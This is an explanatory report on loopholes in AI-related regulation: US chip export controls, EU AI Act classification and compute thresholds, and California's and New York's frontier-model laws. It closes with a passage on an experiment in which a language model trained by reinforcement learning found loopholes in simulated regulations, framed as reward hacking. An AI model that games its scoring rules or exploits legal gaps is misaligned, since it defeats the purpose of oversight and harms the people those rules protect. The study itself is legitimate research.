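Whether a data centre could stay below the 12 million threshold by dividing the work among several Chinese customers depends on whether the rule counts their use separately or together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from a listed country and in another to "companies". If the threshold applied to each customer, one building could serve ten unrelated Chinese firms with 700 H100s each, but those 7,000 chips would reach about nine times the threshold if it applied to all the building's Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster describes the total as one for the data centre, and the word "aggregate" fits that reading better. But the firm also lists the threshold and how use is added up as key issues for companies to raise with BIS before comments close in January 2027.

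Some kinds of customer-splitting fail on either reading. Subsidiaries of one Chinese parent all trace back to the same headquarters, and using a reseller doesn't help because the rule covers indirect access. But detecting either scheme depends on what the supplier knows. BIS requires robust checks on customers' ownership, but a supplier can't easily find an owner who has tried hard to hide.

The text is clearer about how to count chips across sites. It combines the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster defines as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls with 700 H100s each that work as one system therefore count as 1,400 chips. The rule does not appear to combine unconnected halls, even if the same Chinese company rents both, whereas a bank adds up one customer's cash across all its branches.

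The linking test is a sensible way to limit training. A company that wants to train one large model on chips in several places usually has to connect them, which makes them count as one. Leaving the sites unconnected would defeat most of the customer's purpose. The test offers much less protection against running a finished model, because a thousand separate machines can each answer their own users without exchanging anything. BIS wants to limit that use too, since it mentions running advanced models as well as training them.

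The exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, may be easier to abuse. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat, but large Chinese internet companies run them on a huge scale, and the same chips can train language models. To detect a switch, the data-centre operator would have to know what its customer's programs were doing, and cloud companies often avoid looking for privacy reasons. The customer could then easily relabel the work. The duty to get a licence after a change of use still applies, but it can be enforced only if someone notices the change.

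Companies began adapting at once. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to assess whether their facilities might count as a single facility, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Such legal advice is ordinary, but it is also how activity starts to shift below a new threshold.

### Did the limits fail?

DeepSeek's V3 is the best evidence for that view. It competed with leading US models of its time, and DeepSeek trained it on H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 rule. Kimi K3 also came close to the US frontier in 2026, after almost four years of controls. Some also argue that the limits backfire. Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied to keep them loose, arguing that American companies selling abroad help to hold back Chinese rivals. He had an obvious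 commercial interest, but CSET also expected the 2023 rule to push Chinese firms toward domestic alternatives.

Much of the same evidence also suggests that the limits held Chinese companies back. DeepSeek's engineers reported setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips. An H100 would have needed some of that too, but the H800's slower link made the problem harder. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies probably wouldn't rent capacity in Malaysia, or smugglers risk prison, if the chips available in China were as good. Those chips were also scarce. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending his own policy,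 so the figure may be too low.

Kimi K3's implications for the export limits depend on which chips Moonshot used to train it, which is disputed. If Moonshot used Nvidia's best chips, by rental or otherwise, the model is evidence that Chinese companies can get around the limits, but little evidence of what they could do without those chips. It would even suggest that the chips matter a great deal. If Moonshot managed with chips it could lawfully buy at home, the limits look much weaker. The White House's accusation, if true, supports the first interpretation and weakens any claim that Kimi K3 proves chip limits pointless.

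There is good evidence that the limits raised costs, but only weak evidence that they kept Chinese developers far behind. A bunching study cannot settle the question, because there are too few chip designs to compare with a smooth curve, and no one can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

Nvidia offered a chip that passed the 2022 test within about a month, while BIS took a year to change the test. Chinese buyers had the H20 for over a year before its export required a licence. Renting chips abroad remained possible for three years after CSET wrote about it. By then, lack of awareness could not explain the delay, because Commerce had drafted rules and shelved them, including one to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire of the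 Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, took this to mean that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to publish.

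## The EU AI Act's high-risk category: self-classification and systems split into parts

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies most high-risk systems by their intended purpose, which the company that develops the system decides. The Act calls this company the provider and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. No provider has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, which start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so most claims about companies gaming the category are predictions. The evidence so far consists mainly of the law, an amendment from July 2026 and a long draft of official guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

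### Four levels of risk and two routes into "high-risk"

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's requirements apply to them. Some lower-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, such as marking images as AI-generated, and the Act barely regulates the rest. It regulates general-purpose models separately, with a threshold at 10^25 operations of training computation.

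The European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces the legal text on classification, which has two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI systems that are products already regulated by EU safety law, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes filtering job applications and scoring a person's credit.

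In July 2026 the EU narrowed the product route to high-risk status. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a system that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception is useful because it depends on what happens when the system fails rather than on how its maker describes it, a kind of test that Annex III mostly lacks.

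The provider of a high-risk system must use suitable training data, write detailed technical documentation, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system. It must also assess the system against these requirements before sale, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents. Even in this strict tier, the provider carries out the pre-sale assessment itself for most uses listed in Annex III, where outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems.

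### A purpose that the provider writes down

Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May and later extended the consultation by a month to 23 July, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the date for final adoption. The Commission had apparently not adopted the guidelines by late November, because *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reviews recent work on the Act up to 24 November and mentions no final text. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from it.

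Under the draft, a system's class depends on the use its provider intends, as the instructions, advertising and technical documents describe it. The provider must classify the system before it goes on sale.

This makes purpose matter more than technology. A program that ranks vacancies by comparing them with a person's CV is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest jobs to the people on its books, but not if jobseekers run it for themselves and nobody else sees the results. The calculation may be the same in both cases. The Commission treats them differently because the jobseeker controls the second tool, outside any recruitment process. That is sensible, but it means nobody can classify the program by inspecting its code.

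A provider might try to exploit this with a disclaimer, but under the European Commission's draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A company whose terms forbid use in recruitment but whose website shows a manager sorting CVs with the system would have a high-risk system. Similarly, if a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the assistant's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable.

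A provider can stay in the lighter tier if all its materials clearly exclude recruitment. An employer that then adapts the system to sort applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system in its place. The original company would normally have to help by handing over technical documentation, but the Act exempts it if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The strict duties then fall on a customer who did not build the system and may be unable to explain how it works. The system is still formally subject to oversight, but a small employer is much less likely than a software company to know that it has become a provider.

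Adding a person to the process does not lower a system's risk class either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in any case. Otherwise, firms could easily avoid the high-risk class by adding a reviewer. If a tool ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20, the recruiter makes every decision about those 20, but the ranking has already excluded the other 180. The draft gives the example of a background-check tool whose "high risk" flags can eliminate candidates before a caseworker opens their files, even though human review is formally part of the process.

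### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions. All four describe work that should not materially influence a decision about someone. The table gives examples adapted from the draft.

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as useful or less useful |
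| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The third condition allows the system the most influence. The system may compare an official's completed decision with earlier ones and prompt the official to reconsider, and even to change the result. But the official must finish the original assessment before the comparison, and must then review the whole case instead of just accepting the system's flag.

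Once a system meets a condition, the provider may treat it as posing no significant risk without separately testing how dangerous it is, although the Commission admits that some risk may remain. The draft tries to limit that risk by interpreting the conditions narrowly, in light of the general requirement that the system should not materially influence decisions. This gives an authority grounds to refuse an exemption to a system that fits the wording of a condition but steers the outcome. It also makes it harder for honest providers to know whether their systems are exempt.

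A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or likely behaviour. Predicting from people's records how reliable they will be is profiling, but sorting them by age or height isn't necessarily. The rule also applies when the people profiled aren't applicants. The draft describes a tool that looks for odd patterns in a company's hiring. The tool could meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters. A similar tool that works on anonymised records of past hiring is exempt.

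Some providers will be able to redesign a product to qualify for an exemption. A program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, because those determine who can apply. A provider could replace the automatic choice with a form for the recruiter to fill in. If recruiters think about what they enter, this is a lawful adjustment that removes the reason for strict checks. But if the form comes with suggested answers and most recruiters click "accept", the program is still largely choosing the qualifications.

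### What an exempt provider must file

An exemption frees the provider and its customers from the high-risk duties, so an exempt product is also easier to sell. The provider must still write an assessment before sale, covering the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why it does not profile people. Authorities can ask to see the assessment at any time. Under Article 49(2) of the *EU AI Act*, the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database.

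The Commission proposed deleting the registration duty in the package that became the 2026 amendment, but the European Union's final text keeps it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The 2024 version of the Act required the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the countries where the system was available, but the amendment removes both. The provider must still state the system's purpose and the exemption condition it relies on. A journalist or a competitor will be able to find a hiring tool whose provider claims it does a narrow procedural task, but not the argument for that claim, which only the authorities can demand.

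The duties to document and register apply to a provider who accepts that its system is on the Annex III list but claims an exemption. A provider who concludes that its system was never on the list files nothing under these provisions, which leaves a larger gap in the database. A company that wants to avoid attention is therefore better off describing its product as something other than recruitment than claiming a recruitment exemption. Listed and unlisted products can be similar. In advertising, a system that targets advertisements for a particular vacancy at selected people can be high-risk, while one that promotes the company as a good place to work is off the list.

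National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can examine a system's classification and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the high-risk rules. The Act caps fines for breaching a provider's high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the cap is the lower of the two.

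Like the US offence of splitting cash deposits, the penalty for circumvention depends on purpose, which may be difficult to prove here too. An authority can compare the provider's written assessment with its marketing and internal plans, but a provider with a plausible assessment on file can say that it made an honest mistake.

### A hiring tool in three parts

A hiring tool might consist of a CV parser, a scorer and an email writer. The parser extracts education and work history from each CV and puts them in a database. The scorer compares the entries with the job description and gives each applicant a mark out of 100. The email writer writes emails thanking people for applying.

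| Part | If sold alone | Inside the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Exempt | High-risk, because its output feeds the scorer |
| Scorer | High-risk | High-risk |
| Email writer | Exempt | Arguably still exempt if separable and unaffected by the scores |

Two of the parts closely match systems that the draft lists as exempt. One of these example systems organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The European Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, presumably by mistake. The other sends acknowledgement emails with the applicant's name and pronouns. The scorer cannot be exempt because it evaluates candidates, which is on the Annex III list, and its marks influence who gets an interview. It also profiles candidates, since it uses personal data to predict how well they would do the job.

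A provider might therefore offer three products and seek exemptions for two. Under the draft's aggregation rule, a provider must classify several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission says the rule is meant to prevent avoidance, writing that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". The parts lose any exemptions they would have had alone. If the parser misreads a foreign degree as no degree, the scorer will mark the applicant down, so it makes sense to hold the parser to the same standard of accuracy as the scorer.

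Under the rule, a procedural function can keep its exemption if it is separable from the rest of the system and does not shape or feed output that influences the decision. An email tool that sends the same thank-you message to every applicant seems to qualify, at least if the provider can detach it. One that uses the applicants' scores to decide whom to invite would be part of the selection.

Removing the scorer might not take the product out of the high-risk category. Suppose the provider replaces it with a module that marks which of ten requirements each CV meets, and a list that puts the CVs with the most marks at the top. Together these steps rank the applicants, even though each sounds clerical. The marking module would probably be high-risk even by itself, because under the draft, assessing a candidate's fit with the selection criteria counts as high-risk analysis.

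The line between searching and shortlisting is much less clear. A CV database that recruiters can search is exempt. A tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist of matching people from websites and CV databases is high-risk. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for accountants with five years' experience also gets a list of matching people, and those who aren't on it may never hear from the company. The draft does not explain how much matching a search function can do before it becomes a selection tool. If the final version leaves this open, I expect providers to present many shortlisting tools as search functions.

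Applying the aggregation rule also requires someone to be responsible for the combined system. This is easy to settle when one provider sells all the parts, but an employer could buy a parser from one company and a matching module from another and connect them itself. Under the Act, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the employer would probably be responsible. The two sellers might not know what each other's products are doing, much as one bank cannot see the cash that a customer deposits at another.

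### Agents that link steps together

The draft applies the same approach to AI agents. It covers agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. An agent that opens applications, checks them against a job description, drafts a shortlist and books interviews is therefore one high-risk system, even if each step uses a different tool and some of the tools would be exempt on their own.

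The difficulty lies in the word "intended". Scheduling interviews is exempt when the system only matches calendars. But if an employer gives a general office agent 200 applications and asks it to fill ten interview slots, the agent has to choose ten people, so it ranks the applicants. Nobody described the agent as a recruitment tool, and the employer may think of the job as scheduling. The agent has moved from an exempt task to a high-risk one while doing what the employer asked, with no plan to avoid the Act.

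Under the draft, a provider who markets an agent for general office work without consistently excluding recruitment would have a high-risk system from the start. This rule may be too strong. Read literally, it would put most general-purpose assistants in the strict tier, which gives their providers a strong incentive to write consistent exclusions that move responsibility to customers. A classification made before sale also cannot record which steps an agent later chooses, so someone would have to review what it did.

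Who supervises such an agent depends on who built it. If the same company or corporate group makes both the agent and its underlying general-purpose model, the 2026 amendment generally makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising the provider. The office can demand access to the system and inspect the company's premises. If an independent software company builds a hiring agent on another company's model, a national authority will usually supervise it.

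### The objection that companies judge themselves

Amnesty International and other rights groups object that the exemption lets companies decide whether the strict rules apply to them. The company has a financial interest in the answer, and the people its system affects have no part in the decision. A rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked the applications cannot complain that the provider misclassified that software.

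Lawmakers knowingly chose to let providers decide whether their systems qualify for the exemption from the high-risk category. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version in which a provider would notify an authority of its claim, and the authority would have three months to object. The final Act dropped that step and relied on registration, written assessments and later checks. The Commission says providers are responsible for classification, under the authorities' supervision. Approving every claim in advance would also have required officials whom many countries did not yet have in place. Slow progress in setting up national authorities was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

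Both sides can cite that last fact, because it makes prior approval look impractical but also makes it less certain that authorities will catch mistakes afterwards. An open letter that Uuk summarises raises a related concern about the Act's rules for the most advanced models, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. Whether self-classification works under Article 6 will depend on how often authorities examine the written assessments and whether they look for systems that nobody registered.

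Research on how companies classify their systems is scarce. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, reviewed 106 AI systems against the Act as it then stood. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15%.

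The review shows how much people could honestly disagree about classification, but it isn't evidence of gaming, because appliedAI was not classifying its own products with its own money at stake. It also predates the final exemption and the draft guidelines, whose many examples should settle some of the unclear cases. Once the database has more entries, researchers could run a better test by counting how many hiring tools claim each condition for the exemption and comparing those claims with the products' advertising, though they would miss tools whose providers never registered.

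### A reason to launch early

The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because of a delay in the technical standards that providers can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

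A system put on the market before the new dates is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. According to the amendment, a provider that has lawfully sold even one copy before the relevant date can keep selling the same system afterwards without meeting the requirements. A hiring tool that first goes on sale on 1 December 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to an identical tool launched two days later. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but tools that private employers use have no final deadline.

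This spares companies from rebuilding products they designed under the old rules, and it may do little harm for a machine that leaves the factory in its final form. But software changes constantly. A provider that replaces the language model in its hiring tool every few months will have to decide each time whether the change is significant, and will have a reason to decide that it is not.

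## Compute thresholds for the most capable AI models

The EU's high-risk category depends on what a provider writes about a system's purpose. A separate part of the AI Act and two US state laws instead identify the most capable AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate this number before training starts. But a model can be more capable than expected from its training compute, and a developer that never releases a model can avoid many of the duties.

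### Why lawmakers count operations

A general-purpose model can write software, translate or answer medical questions, so a list of intended uses is a poor guide to its risks. Developers have made models more capable largely by giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and training them on more tokens (words or parts of words). Training compute rises with both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but the Commission chose it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and a precise list of capabilities was not feasible.

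The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to adjust it. With 15 trillion tokens:

- 70 billion parameters give 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU line of 10^25.
- 120 billion parameters give 1.08 × 10^25, just above it.
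- About 1.1 trillion parameters give 10^26, the line in California and New York.

The developer of the 120-billion-parameter model could get below the EU threshold by training it on 13.8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. This 8% cut would probably make the model only slightly less capable.

The formula suits models that use every parameter for every token. For models that don't, of which there are many, a developer can count the operations performed, or multiply the number of chips by their running time, top speed and average utilisation. The Commission counts every operation equally, whereas the US measure of chip performance gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. The Commission also accepts a 30% margin of error, so a provider could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

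### The EU presumption above 10^25

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Capability is the legal test, but the article presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

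Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must first give notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must still track the total, since any later training it does counts toward the same model, even if it gives the updated version a new name.

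The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must supply evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. Safeguards don't count as evidence, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

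The option to ask for an exemption becomes more important with time. The standard for "most advanced" keeps rising, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it, so the threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the leaders. Each provider has to make its own case for an exemption.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation makes it less worthwhile to stop just short of the threshold, but a developer that does so can still gain time, because its duties start only when the Commission notifies it of the decision. If a provider crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission, its duties run from the moment of crossing, and it may face a fine.

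### California's and New York's line at 10^26

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases such a model, and must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

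The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that large developers have been able to register since November 10.

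The change in New York matters most for a laboratory that spends heavily and sells little. A company that has spent $2 billion of investors' money on training and has no product would have been a large developer under the first version but is not under the second, however capable its model is. The revenue test also looks back a year, so a company whose revenue first passes the threshold in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028. A similar delay kept Silicon Valley Bank in a lightly monitored tier. Because the test counts affiliates' revenue, a big company cannot avoid it by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

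The heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold, so a developer can avoid them by staying under either one. Nvidia escaped the first US chip controls in a similar way, by lowering only one of two figures. A company is unlikely to turn away revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework, but it might accept a slightly smaller training run. The EU's rules are harder to get around because the Commission can also designate models that fall below the compute threshold.

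Congress may override both state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### How capability comes apart from the number

Developers can get a capable model with less compute by distillation, which is training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate those outputs, including outputs the developer discards, but not the operations that trained the larger model.

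Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. A 500-billion-parameter model generated 2 trillion of those tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 4.7 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. Training the larger model might have taken another 4.5 × 10^25 operations, but those don't count toward the total. If the developer had instead generated 10 trillion tokens and kept only the best 2 trillion, generation alone would have taken 10^25 operations, and the total would be over the threshold.

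The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text. The same 10 trillion tokens would add nothing to the count if someone had already put them online.

The first version of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, dropped that clause from its definitions, and California's law never had one. In both states, a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

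A developer can also have a model use more compute when it answers. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 140 billion operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10^13. If the model first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute and may be far better. The training total is 6.3 × 10^24 operations either way. The EU and both states count the compute used to train a model to reason like this, but not the compute it later uses to reason for users.

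The third route is to modify an existing model. In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

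Under the rule, whether anyone must notify the Commission depends on who does the extra training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2.9 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.19 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does the extra training instead, it has used just under a third of the original compute, so it normally doesn't become a provider and nobody has to notify. The developer would still have to notify if it hired a contractor, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

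California and New York count the compute from a developer's later fine-tuning together with that of the original training run. But both define a frontier developer as someone who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations for the training, so a company that adds a little training to another's model seems to fall outside their laws. Companies that only use or host others' models, or build applications on them, are clearly outside New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

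| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data with another model | Counts unless the data is public | Definitions do not mention it |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Does not count | Definitions do not mention it |
| Answering users | Does not count | Does not count |
| Further training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Further training by another company | New provider above one third | Apparently only if that company itself uses more than 10^26 |

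### Models that stay inside the company

A model can cause some of the harms these laws address even if it has no customers. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or one that evades its developer's control. But the duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer deploys a model, and both states now define "deploy" as making it available to a third party, so a developer can use a model internally indefinitely without publishing a report.

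New York's first version would have closed this path by defining deployment to include the developer's own use, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A large developer would have needed to publish a safety protocol before using a model in its own business.

Large developers in both states still have some duties for internal models. Their frameworks must cover the risks of internal use, and they must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. In California the developer may set another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the state office must agree to it. The summaries are confidential. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send them, so the start-up with $2 billion and no product could run a very capable model internally and have to send the state little beyond incident reports. California requires these reports within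 15 days of discovering an incident, and New York within 72 hours.

The EU's rules apply to providers that place a model on the market. The European Commission interprets this to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that decides customers' complaints would therefore be covered. It is much less clear whether the rules would cover a model that only helps to design its successor, since the company could say that none of its current products depend on it. The rules are easiest to avoid for a model that its developer never intends to release, because a company that plans a release should notify the Commission before training and manage the risks from the start of the main training run.

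### Staying below on purpose, or simply needing less

A model may fall below a compute threshold because its developer wanted to avoid the duties, or because better methods made the extra computing unnecessary. DeepSeek's V3 fits the second description. Its training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to roughly 5 × 10^24 operations at the H800's 16-bit speed and the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples. That is half the EU threshold. The EU duties were still months away when DeepSeek trained V3, so the scarcity of chips in China explains its low compute use better than the threshold does.

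Neither the state laws nor the Commission's guidelines identify a developer that has deliberately kept its training compute below a threshold. That is weak evidence that none has, because the guidelines came out before the EU duties applied, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. A total just under 10^25 FLOP wouldn't prove intent either. There are too few large models to test whether they bunch below the threshold, and the 30% margin makes the threshold imprecise. Better evidence would be a planning document showing that a developer cut a training run because of the threshold, or a run that stopped early while the model was still improving quickly.

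### Compute, capability tests or company size

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so it can notify a regulator before the model exists. Capabilities can be forecast in advance, but they can't be tested until there is a model. Testing methods are also unsettled. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators might use inconsistent methods. A developer that benefits from a low score might also not try very hard to bring out the model's full capabilities.

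Lawmakers care about capability, and only a capability test would catch a distilled model or one that reasons for a long time before answering. As developers find more ways to improve a model without a larger training run, a compute threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to cover. The Commission's guidelines leave room to use benchmarks later, and the Act already lets the Commission add them to the criteria for systemic risk. Compute works better for choosing which models regulators should examine than for making the final decision on a model's tier.

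Company size serves a different purpose, which for the California Legislature was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford compliance staff, and it is harder to manipulate than total training compute. A rule based on the company can also cover all its models, including those it doesn't release. But revenue reflects past sales and doesn't measure what a model can do. The Legislature conceded in the same law that smaller companies' models may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need further legislation.

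## An experiment in which language models found loopholes in simulated regulations

In all the regimes described so far, bankers, chip designers and their lawyers found the gaps in the rules. In June 2026, a team led by Wei Liu, a doctoral student at King's College London, reported an experiment testing whether a language model would find gaps in simulated regulations without being asked to.

The idea came from research on reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used to train or grade it without doing what its designers intended. A coding model that earns points for passing tests may learn to recognise the tests instead of writing a working program. Liu wondered whether a model that games its training rules would also game laws, according to ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026), which relays interviews from the journal *Science*. Laws resemble training measures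 because they attach rewards and penalties to what officials can observe and often leave their purpose partly unstated.

### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a scoring system gives each attempt a number. The training program then adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

Liu's team built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Clark (2026) describes its three sets in *Import AI 460*, a newsletter on AI research. The 32 historical systems come from real regulations with known loopholes, such as rules on seabed mining rights and credit-card points. The team removed regulators' later fixes and kept them as an answer key. The 20 synthetic systems contain planted loopholes. A language model created the 20 fictional systems by rewriting the synthetic ones as invented worlds. It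 turned a hospital into a "restoration sanctum", for example, but kept the scoring and the loophole the same.

In each system, the model received a role, the rules and a list of outcomes that earned or lost points, then wrote a plan in ordinary prose. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the plan to a list of possible actions, estimated the results and added up the points. For example, a traveller buying airline tickets earned one point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving, so a plan that saved $120 and got the traveller there would earn 170 points.

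The instructions were to get a high score and did not mention loopholes. When a plan exploited a loophole, Gemini wrote a new rule (a "patch") meant to close it, and later plans had to comply with that rule too. The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is fairly small, and anyone can download it. It trained separately on each system for ten rounds of six plans.

### What training added

On the historical set, the trained model matched 61.25% of the real fixes, meaning at least one of its plans exploited the gap the fix had closed. Its precision, the share of its proposed loopholes that corresponded to a real fix, was 90.85%. The team ran three other methods for comparison.

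| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Sampling the untrained model many times | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeatedly combining the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Untrained model, shown the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Without training, the model matched 53.75% of the historical fixes when given sixty tries. The percentages are consistent with ten fixes per system, or 320 in total. If so, training raised the number matched from 172 to 196, less than one extra fix per system. The model therefore had most of this ability before the experiment began.

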